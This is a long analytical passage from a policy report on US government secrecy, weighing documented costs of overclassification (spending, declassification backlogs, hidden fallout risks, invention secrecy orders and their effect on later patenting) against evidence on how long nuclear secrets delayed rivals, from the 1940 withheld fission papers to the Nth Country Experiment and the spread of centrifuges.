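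The appeals panel has not been able to make up for the lack of reform. It had 221 appeals waiting in fiscal 2010 and 1,286 in fiscal 2019, when it decided only 24. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than fifty years. It had barely shrunk by August 2026.

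## What overclassification has cost

Secrecy costs money and keeps information from people who could have used it. Overclassification has these costs without protecting the country in return, but almost no published figure separates them from the costs of justified secrecy. Agencies add up what they spend on all their secrets, and researchers compare secret inventions with open ones without judging whether the secrecy was justified.

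Multiplying total spending on classification by the share of secrets that are needless would not give the cost of overclassification, even if someone knew that share. If half the papers in a guarded vault could safely be public, removing them would save very little, because the agency would still need the vault, the guards and the background checks. A needless secret can also do far more damage than its share of the spending suggests if it hides a danger that people could have avoided.

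### What the government spends

Agencies began estimating their spending on classification in the mid-1990s, and ISOO published the totals. When the Moynihan Commission reported in 1997, the estimate for fiscal 1995 was about $5.6 billion, of which agencies spent about $2.7 billion and contractors about $2.9 billion. Agency spending then rose almost sevenfold by fiscal 2017, or roughly fourfold after inflation.

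| Fiscal year | Government spending on classification |
|---|---|
| 1995 | about $2.7 billion |
| 2000 | about $4.3 billion |
| 2009 | $8.8 billion |
| 2010 | $10.2 billion |
| 2015 | $16.2 billion |
| 2016 | $16.9 billion |
| 2017 | $18.4 billion |

The figure for 2000 comes from *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, those for 2009 and 2010 from the National Coalition for History, and those for 2015 and 2016 from the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The last figure comes from the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). Contractors spent another $1.5 billion in 2017, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018).

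The early figures are rough. In fiscal 1997 contractors' estimates fell by 73 percent while the government's rose by 28 percent, and the real cost of guards and safes rarely changes that fast. The 2010 total also excluded some large spenders, including the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and other intelligence agencies. The CIA filled in a cost form for 2017, so some of the rise may come from later totals covering more agencies.

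Most of the money goes on protection. The first category on the CIA's cost form, *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2017), is personnel security, which includes running the clearance program and investigating applicants. In fiscal 2000 the government spent only $213 million on managing classification, including deciding what to make secret. That was about 5 percent of its total security classification costs, and declassification took a similar share. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* suggests that spending more on deciding what to classify might save money later, because the government must store, track and eventually review everything it classifies by mistake.

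Any such saving would come slowly. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that in 2016 the number of new secrets fell to a record low while spending reached a record high. An agency that makes fewer new secrets still has to protect its old ones, along with the people and computer networks that handle them.

The totals also leave out indirect costs, such as repeating research because the first results were secret, or holding every meeting in a secure room. By one estimate, information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. Nobody has measured these costs well, and that estimate is an upper limit for some projects, so it doesn't apply to classified work in general.

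The published series ends with fiscal 2017. When that year's figures came out, Mark Bradley, director of the Information Security Oversight Office, warned that the system's problems needed attention, "otherwise something is going to snap". In its report for the following year, the office said it was overhauling how it collected data and that the work would take several years. The public therefore has no recent total to compare with the office's 2025 request for new investment.

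### Why old secrets pile up

Reviewing old documents is expensive, which is one reason for the backlogs. In 1992 the National Archives put the cost of reviewing records in bulk at about seven cents a page. In 1996 some agencies estimated that checking a document line by line cost a dollar or more per page. The Army reviewed about 41.8 million pages in 1999 at roughly 40 cents each, or about $17 million. At a dollar a page, the same work would have cost nearly $42 million.

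Agencies can clear a backlog cheaply by reviewing documents quickly, but quick reviews released weapon secrets at Los Alamos in the 1970s. Careful review is slow even on a small scale. In 1988 and 1989, staff at a uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, reviewed 342 technical documents that filled two feet of shelf. They needed an average of 17 minutes to judge each document and another 9 to notify the records center, which then had its own paperwork to complete.

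Reviewers also have to work out why a document was classified decades earlier, often with nobody left to ask. Strictly speaking, this work is a cost of overclassification only when the document never needed protection. In that case, the government pays to guard the document and pays again to find out that it is harmless, while a researcher may wait years to see it. The queue at the government's appeals panel shows that such waits are common.

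### Intelligence that officials did not share

The 9/11 Commission gave the best-known account of secrecy keeping officials from sharing information with one another. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa to enter the United States. In March it learned that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have either man added to a watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

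Meanwhile, an FBI analyst withheld some of what she knew about Mihdhar from colleagues investigating the bombing of an American warship. The information came from the National Security Agency, which restricted the use of its reports in criminal cases. When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar in August, she told one of those investigators that he could not join the search. The commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that everyone involved was confused about them.

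In its 2004 report, the commission also blamed the lopsided incentives that earlier inquiries had described. It said security rules encouraged overclassification and excessive compartmentalization, and it wanted to replace "need to know" with "need to share."

The story of the hijackers is mainly about compartmentalization, which is a different problem from overclassification. The analyst and the investigators all had clearances, and the government had good reason to keep the reports from the public. The harm came from rules that limited what people with clearances could share with each other, so halving the number of classified documents might have made no difference.

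One finding does concern secrecy from the public. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been taking flying lessons in Minnesota. Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the plotters, later told interrogators that the attack's organizer would have called it off if he had known about the arrest. The commission thought that publicity might have derailed the plot. That conclusion rests on what a prisoner said under interrogation, and no official could have known at the time that an announcement would have that effect.

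Sharing reports more widely helps the right analysts see them, but it also makes it easier for a leaker to get them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had been able to copy them because agencies had put them on a widely shared network.

### What the public could not judge

Secrecy can also leave voters, courts and even presidents to decide without evidence that the government already has. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this, but Richard Nixon, the vice president and Kennedy's opponent, could not reveal it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* suggests that this may have affected the result, since Kennedy won very narrowly. There was good reason to keep the flights secret,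 however, so the episode is better evidence of the harm secrecy can do than of harm from overclassification.

**Venona.** Moynihan thought the secrecy around the Venona decryptions was needless and had enormous consequences. From 1946, Army codebreakers were reading parts of wartime Soviet messages that referred, mostly by cover names, to Americans who had spied for Moscow. According to a 1949 FBI memorandum, General Omar Bradley took personal responsibility for deciding whether to tell the president. Moynihan concluded that Bradley never did, so Harry Truman dismissed accusations of Soviet spying that the Army could have shown to be partly true.

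Moynihan argued that publishing the messages around 1950 would have settled who had spied and who had not. Liberals could not have denied that the spying took place, and Senator Joseph McCarthy would have found it harder to accuse innocent people. The government released the messages only in 1995, although the Soviet Union had learned of the project in the 1940s from two of its agents, William Weisband and Kim Philby.

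Historians have questioned several steps in this argument. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who edited the messages for publication in 1996, found no definitive evidence that anyone had told Truman about Venona, but they could not rule it out. Truman also had much of the substance from other sources. In November 1945 the FBI sent the White House names supplied by Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence. Truman may have doubted the accusations because he distrusted the FBI and his political opponents. In that case, decoded messages might have helped persuade him, but only if he trusted the people who had decoded them.

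Publication might not have settled the public argument either. The messages were fragmentary, and analysts had to infer who was behind many of the cover names. People still dispute some of those identifications. In 1956 FBI officials decided against using the messages in court, partly because judges might have rejected them as hearsay. And although Moscow knew about the project, it may not have known which messages the Army had read. Moynihan's case is strong for the later decades, when few of the agents were still at risk, but much more speculative for 1950.

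Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about 100 nuclear devices in the open air in Nevada. The fallout spread iodine-131, a radioactive substance that settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from these tests would cause 10,000 to 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

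The Commission publicly assured people that the tests were safe, but it agreed to warn film manufacturers before tests so that they could protect their products, as *The New York Times* reported in 1997. Fallout had been spoiling photographic film, and Eastman Kodak had threatened to sue. The Commission did not warn dairy farmers or parents. A warning would have been useful because iodine-131 has a half-life of only eight days. Families could have switched to powdered milk for a few weeks, and dairies could have stored contaminated milk as cheese until it was safe.

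The cancer estimate is for cases caused by the tests, and nobody can say how many of them a warning would have prevented. The range is so wide because the estimate comes from a model of doses received forty years earlier. But telling people where fallout was likely to land would have revealed little or nothing about how to build a bomb. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* calls some of the secrecy about fallout unnecessary and says it contributed significantly to the public's loss of trust in the Commission.

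The Commission's own orders on documents about the wartime radiation experiments are the clearest evidence that nuclear classification hid health risks for reasons unrelated to security. Officials might defend the silence about fallout as an attempt to avoid panic, but they have no such defense for keeping the experiments secret.

### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the atomic bomb complained that compartmentalization slowed them down. Civilian scientists had introduced the practice in 1940, before the Army took over the project, to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The secretary of the civilian research committee later said that such rigid rules had been unnecessary, though he thought they had made the services more willing to share information.

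Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb project from the beginning, told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing they could separate enough light uranium, the isotope that splits easily, to make bombs. He thought they should have realized this in the fall of 1940. British scientists, who could talk to one another more freely, worked it out and told the American government in mid-1941. Without the delay, Szilard said, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944.

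Quist, the historian of classification, accepts that compartmentalization caused a significant delay in at least one instance, citing Szilard's testimony. The loss of months in 1940 and 1941 is plausible, but Szilard's larger claim holds only if that early delay also postponed the end of the project. The government was spending very little on uranium in 1940, and the huge factories that produced the bomb material took years to build. Szilard had also resented the security rules for years.

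A better-documented delay involved thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the Navy had developed. General Groves of the Manhattan Project knew by December 1942 that a pilot plant was running, but the project did not adopt the method until 1944. Szilard testified that it did so only after at least two scientists broke the rules and passed information between compartments. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory then officially requested the information it already had. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Secrecy was not the only cause of the delay, because Groves had known about the method and not used it.

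The story of a near-accident at Oak Ridge is weaker still. Workers at the Y-12 plant there handled highly enriched uranium dissolved in water, which can start a chain reaction and release a lethal burst of radiation if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the staff learned of this danger only because a visitor from Los Alamos happened to break the rules and mention it.

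Quist says only that an accident "allegedly" almost occurred. In 1988 J. M. Googin told him that the staff had already known about the danger and designed their equipment to avoid it. The visitor suggested a larger margin of safety, which the plant adopted, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos, gave a more alarming account in his memoirs. Both accounts rely on decades-old memories. Even if no one nearly died, there is still a case for telling workers about hazards in their own plant, and a safety rule should not depend on a chance visit.

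Groves defended his rules by saying that scientists who knew about the whole project would be "frittering from one thing to another". He also admitted to senators in 1946 that scientists work better when they know about related fields, and that he was perhaps reducing some people's ability to do their best work, but he thought security mattered more.

### Invention secrecy

Patent secrecy orders provide better evidence about research, because they leave dates, numbers and a public record once the government lifts them. They also show how the government treats ideas from people who never worked for it. Unlike nuclear information, an invention becomes secret under this system only if an official decides it should.

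Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens applications and sends the sensitive ones to defense agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then cannot receive a patent. An inventor who discloses the invention without permission risks prison and the loss of patent rights. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

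Private inventors can hardly tell in advance what will attract a secrecy order. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the categories that guided screeners in 1971, which included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. The newer lists that the government has released are almost entirely blacked out. An inventor can petition against an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may not know what the objection is.

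Before the 1951 Act, Congress had allowed these orders only in wartime or when war seemed close. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that Congress had never explained why they were needed in peacetime. Orders accumulated because the Act let existing ones continue without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that Truman had declared in December 1950. For this purpose, the emergency ended in 1978, so the orders stayed in force until March 1979.

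The number of invention secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, more than at any of those earlier dates.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
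|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |

Agencies imposed 674 orders in these five years and lifted 81. The total grows mainly because agencies hardly ever lift old orders. In fiscal 2018, by contrast, they lifted 77 and imposed 85, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies are supposed to reconsider each order every year. Some old inventions may still be dangerous, but it would be surprising if no more than about one in a hundred had become harmless.

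Most of the new orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors, who already expect secrecy. The burden on private inventors is heavy, but Nestor calculates that the orders affect about 15 of them a year.

**Compensation.** The 1951 Act lets inventors claim compensation for damage from a secrecy order. Inventors filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, although its patent board requested more than 41,000 orders over about the same period. The department denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Congress resolved one through a private bill. The other ten were still undecided, five of them in court.

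The rules discouraged people from claiming compensation, so the small number of claims is weak evidence that the orders did little damage, although they probably did little where the government owned the invention. If an invention was useful only to the government, defense agencies argued that the inventor had lost nothing unless the government used it. An inventor with a civilian product had to prove how much it would have sold, when nobody had been allowed to sell it. The House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

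One of the committee's cases shows how secrecy can continue after the reason for it has gone. In 1963 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for a military aircraft. The material itself was classified Confidential because a laboratory could have analyzed it. By June 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of scrap waiting to be destroyed. Destroying the scrap at Conductron and elsewhere would have cost about $650,000, and the molten metal would have stuck to the furnace, making the furnace Confidential too.

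The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained for more than four years afterward, until February 1975. The company had told the Air Force that it saw commercial uses for the material. Unlike the spending totals, this delay was due entirely to overclassification, since the government had already decided that the tiles no longer needed protection.

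### What secrecy orders did to later inventions

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, used the Patent Office's secrecy orders from the Second World War to measure these effects on a large scale. The office made more than 11,000 applications secret during the war, about one in every 25. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

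**Effects on firms.** Gross compared patenting before 1940 and after 1945 by firms that had received at least one secrecy order, according to how much of each firm's wartime work the government had made secret. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the mass release did not cover them.

If the government made all of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field secret, the firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field between 1946 and 1950, relative to its prewar record, than a firm with almost no secret applications. The gap was 30 points in the early 1950s and still 25 points in the late 1950s. For small firms, it was 67 points between 1946 and 1950. Gross found no clear effect on firms that had contracts with the government's wartime research office, perhaps because they still had a customer for their secret inventions.

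Firms might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains the result, because the effect was stronger among small firms, and large firms are usually better able to rely on trade secrets. But patent records can't rule it out.

**Effects on other inventors.** Patents list the earlier patents to which they are related, so economists count these citations to trace how one invention leads to others. A simple comparison would mislead here, because officials picked out important inventions, which attract more citations anyway. Gross instead used the fact that an application filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. The calculation was:

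effect of shorter secrecy = (S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀)

S is the share of that year's secret patents that later patents cited, and N is the share for open patents of the same type and year. Subtracting N removes changes that affected all patents. If officials were equally selective in both years, the second subtraction removes the citation advantage that secret inventions had because they were more important.

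After these adjustments, secret patents from 1945 held by firms without wartime research contracts were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The pattern was also absent for patents held by wartime contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

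The lost citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Inventors eventually built on the hidden work, but a few years' worth of improvements seems never to have appeared. Sales also suffered for a time. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms and found almost none from secret patents in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference between secret and other patents had disappeared.

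The orders did keep information from the public. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945 onward. Gross could not tell whether the country invented less overall, because the fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly before and after the war.

Conditions in a world war may not apply in peacetime, but in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) found a similar effect under the current law, the 1951 Act. They examined patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had first kept secret and then released. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret inventions had built on. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, fewer new inventions should build on those older patents too.

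They matched each of these older patents with others of the same type and year that had received exactly the same number of citations up to the secrecy order. The matched patents were meant to differ only in that the invention building on them was open rather than secret. The main comparison covered orders that lasted more than three years, with 505 patents in the secret lines of research and 1,244 in the open ones.

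While the orders were in force, the patents in the secret lines received about 1.35 fewer citations each. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this a 41 percent fall because they divide it by the whole sample's average, 3.31. Dividing by the open group's average, 3.72, gives about 36 percent, a better measure of what the secret lines lost. Another statistical model, designed for counts, gave 29 percent. The gap did not close in the five years after the government released the inventions.

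They also checked orders that had lasted less than a year and found no effect, as expected, because the Patent Office did not publish applications at the time and usually took about two years to examine them anyway. They found a clear drop even among companies that did no research for the Defense Department, so defense contractors switching to secret work cannot explain the whole result.

The matching still can't account for everything that led officials to pick one invention over another. If they chose fields where most later work would also be secret, the study would attribute the effect of many orders to one. But the two studies use different periods and comparisons, and both find that a field loses several years of follow-on inventions when secrecy lasts a long time.

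### Which costs are best established

The evidence is strongest that secrecy slows later invention, because this is the only harm for which researchers have compared secret work with similar open work. The finding may not apply to all classified information, since most classified documents do not describe inventions. Justified and needless secrecy orders do the same damage to later inventors, but an order on a harmless invention brings no benefit.

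The government spends many billions of dollars a year on secrecy. The published figures are old and crude, and nobody knows how much the government could save by classifying less.

Officials' own records show that some of the secrecy about health risks was needless, which the spending figures can't show, but nobody can calculate how much illness it caused. Hiding these risks is still the most serious consequence on the list, because people lost the chance to protect themselves.

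The failures before September 11 are well documented, but needless classification was at most a small part of them. The weakest claims are about what would have happened with less secrecy: that the United States could have had the bomb by mid-1944, or that publishing Venona would have weakened McCarthy. Both are possible, but neither should count for much in deciding how much secrecy a new technology needs.

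## What nuclear secrecy gained, and for how long

Secrecy may be worth its drawbacks if it keeps a weapon from a rival, even for a few years. The best-known example is from 1940, when American physicists withheld results that they feared would help Nazi Germany. The United States did not yet have a bomb project or a law on nuclear information.

### The papers physicists withheld in 1940

Leo Szilard first tried to organize secrecy about uranium fission research in early 1939. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard and a few friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep sending their fission papers to journals, so that there would be a record of who had made each discovery first, but to delay printing. Several leading British and American physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because an American news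 service seemed to have published the main result already.

In April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. This is good evidence that publishing could speed up a rival's research.

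Szilard had more success the next year. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he kept the result secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked too. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of that process.

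The protests over the Berkeley paper helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen American papers on fission before publication. Journal editors cooperated voluntarily and the government took no part, so whatever this secrecy gained did not require a classification law.

In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German scientists turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist suggests it could have altered the German program.

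*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on this by recalculating the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe did overestimate neutron absorption because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, but Fermi used the same value. Bothe's graphite was also much less pure. Park and colleagues put its absorption at 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite that made the first American reactor work and 3.2 for pure carbon.

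The main problem was boron, which heating could not remove. American physicists solved it in the winter of 1941–42, when they learned of an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. Germany had no such supply and was short of coke even for steel.

German scientists also discovered the boron impurity in carbon without American help. Wilhelm Hanle detected it in April 1941. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The army then gave up the project because the work would not decide the war. The physicist Gottstein likewise attributes the end of German bomb work to its cost and slowness.

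The Germans would have learned from the American figure that pure carbon worked, but they would still have needed a source of it. If they had seen the figure in mid-1940, they might have searched harder for one, so the secrecy may have helped a little. But it also kept the result from British scientists. According to Weart, they too thought carbon an unlikely choice, and the result could have led them to a different approach.

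### Why so few states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no known terrorist group has built one.

The broadest argument for nuclear secrecy is that it delays countries seeking a bomb. The basic physics has been public since 1945, but a government that wants a bomb must still rediscover or steal many details that the nuclear powers have never released. That takes time and money. In the meantime, other countries may notice and intervene, or the government may lose interest, so secrecy can prevent some bombs even if every secret eventually gets out.

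But there are other good explanations for the small number. Japan and Germany have for decades had the scientists and the nuclear industry to build a bomb, so a lack of knowledge is not what stops them. Both rely on American promises of defense and have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Nearly every other state has also promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

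Materials are an even bigger obstacle. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state usually needs large, expensive plants to make either. A terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal or buy its material. The National Security Archive calls access to these materials the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, though it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

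The number of nuclear states therefore can't show how much secrecy contributed. Better evidence comes from cases in which a country obtained the secrets or a team tried to do without them.

### What Soviet spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Its most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He passed on a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions, and data on gaseous diffusion, the main American method of enriching uranium.

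Several people have estimated how much time this saved. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) considered Fuchs together with three other men. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a figure for Fuchs alone in an interview reported in the November 1950 newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarizes the historian David Holloway's view.

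| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Whose spying |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | One to two years | Fuchs |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Bruno Pontecorvo, Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass |
| David Holloway | Months or even years | All Soviet atomic spies |
| Estimate cited by History Today | Six months to two years | Fuchs |

If spying saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, better secrecy that kept the same information from it would have delayed its bomb until some time between early 1950 and the summer of 1951.

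The figure is weaker than it looks. The committee had no access to Soviet records, so it asked how much further ahead the American program would have been if Americans had known early in the war what Soviet spies had learned by the end of 1945. It also counted Pontecorvo, who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, without establishing that he had passed on any secrets before then.

American forecasts are no better a measure of the time the Soviets saved by spying. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb around mid-1953, though it allowed for one in 1950. The gap between 1953 and the actual test in 1949 may partly reflect forecasting error, because the CIA was still revising its estimate of how much uranium the Soviet Union had.

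In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Soviet officials did not know in August 1945 where they would get enough uranium for their nuclear program. That year a Soviet team had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, reportedly said that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By some estimates, all of Fuchs's spying saved about the same amount of time.

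Stolen information also helped only when its recipients trusted it and could use it. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. When Kurchatov read the report about a year later, he took it very seriously. He had strong physicists to work with, and Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly.

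### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts worried about an unknown "Nth country" that might be next. In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could design a credible bomb from open sources.

It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and worked on the project part-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could request calculations and technical help, but a committee of laboratory staff answered only in writing, because the organizers feared that the designers might infer from even a raised eyebrow whether they were on the right track.

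The group finished its design in December 1966. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at three person-years. The designers chose a plutonium bomb even though they thought a simpler uranium weapon would have taken much less time. According to the National Security Archive, Frank, an experienced weapons designer, later told the group that its bomb would have worked and produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

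This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy could not keep a first-generation bomb design from a capable state for long. Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the designers knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. But they worked part-time and could not discuss their ideas with other specialists, limits that a real program would not have.

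The result does not mean that any three physicists could do the same. Frank said the designers were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Senior Livermore staff stood in for the people who would have run experiments and some of the computations in a real program, so their answers may have been better than a small country could have obtained. The designers also noted possible security leaks during the project, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

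They never had to build anything, either. A cost study attached to the report assumed about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus about $10 million a year in running costs, including pay for several hundred people. The experiment tested how well secrecy protected a design and left out the most expensive part of getting a bomb.

The government treated the work as born secret. The designers needed clearances to see what they had produced, and the Department of Energy still withholds the list of unclassified sources they read. Withholding the list is consistent with the department's position in the *Progressive* case that a selection of public facts can itself be secret.

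### Skills that documents do not convey

Some of the knowledge a bomb program needs is hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and perhaps cannot. A machinist's feel for a difficult metal and a designer's sense of which calculations to trust are both tacit.

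MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Frank made a similar point when he introduced briefings on the Livermore experiment. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The Soviet experience supports him. Soviet scientists acknowledged that the stolen information had helped them avoid false trails, but they still had to answer many questions themselves.

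The importance of tacit knowledge weakens one common argument for secrecy. If a country with the right documents would still have struggled, then some of the delay that people credit to classification was due to a lack of experience. The importance of tacit knowledge also suggests that controlling documents is less useful than controlling what experienced people do and whom they teach. Clearance rules and secrecy agreements can limit both, although they can't stop a determined defector.

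Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists things a state needs besides tacit knowledge, including enriched uranium or plutonium, money, several kinds of specialist, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. The Livermore experiment suggests that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle to designing a bomb on paper than to building one that works.

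### The spread of the gas centrifuge

Secrecy is harder to defend in the case of gas centrifuges, because several governments tried to contain the technology and failed. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had captured and put to work on uranium enrichment, went home in 1956. He later rebuilt the Soviet centrifuge at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, and later in the decade it asked American companies to stop their own centrifuge work.

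The secret leaked again through an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment venture. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan could make highly enriched uranium in the 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

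Libya got much less from the leaked centrifuge designs than Pakistan did. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003, it had centrifuges, thousands of parts and documents on bomb design, but it had not enriched any uranium. Pakistan had A. Q. Khan himself, along with many trained engineers and years of government support. The difference suggests that tacit knowledge and organization still mattered after the designs leaked, though Libya also had less time.

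Secrecy may well have slowed the spread of centrifuges in the 1960s. Nobody can say by how much, because few governments were trying to build them then and exporting countries also restricted some of the equipment.

### The 1970 task force

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, tried to estimate how long technical secrets last. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included the hydrogen bomb designer Edward Teller. They guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information. They expected rivals to discover secrets independently, steal them or learn them in some other way.

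The task force called this a guess and did not support it with a count of secrets and when they got out. It also wasn't entirely consistent, since its summary described even five years as unlikely. But the members had long experience of secret research, and some had reason to value it, so their skepticism deserves some weight.

The task force used the hydrogen bomb as its main historical example, observing that American and Soviet secrecy had not long delayed Britain or China in developing one. China took less than three years after its first atomic test, but France, which the task force did not mention, took more than eight. Secrecy apparently hindered France much more than China, or the two governments put very different amounts of effort into the work.

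The task force also compared fields with more and less secrecy. It credited the 1946 release of wartime research with increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computers. Research on civilian reactors sped up after the government opened that field in the mid-1950s. The task force doubted that transistors would have developed as well without mostly open research.

This comparison can't prove that openness caused the progress. Computers and transistors had large commercial markets, which would have attracted money and talent under almost any rules. Private companies were also entering the reactor business at the time. The task force did not examine a similar field that had stayed secret, so it could not say how fast these fields would have grown under secrecy. Gross's study of wartime patents, which made such a comparison, is better evidence that secrecy slows research.

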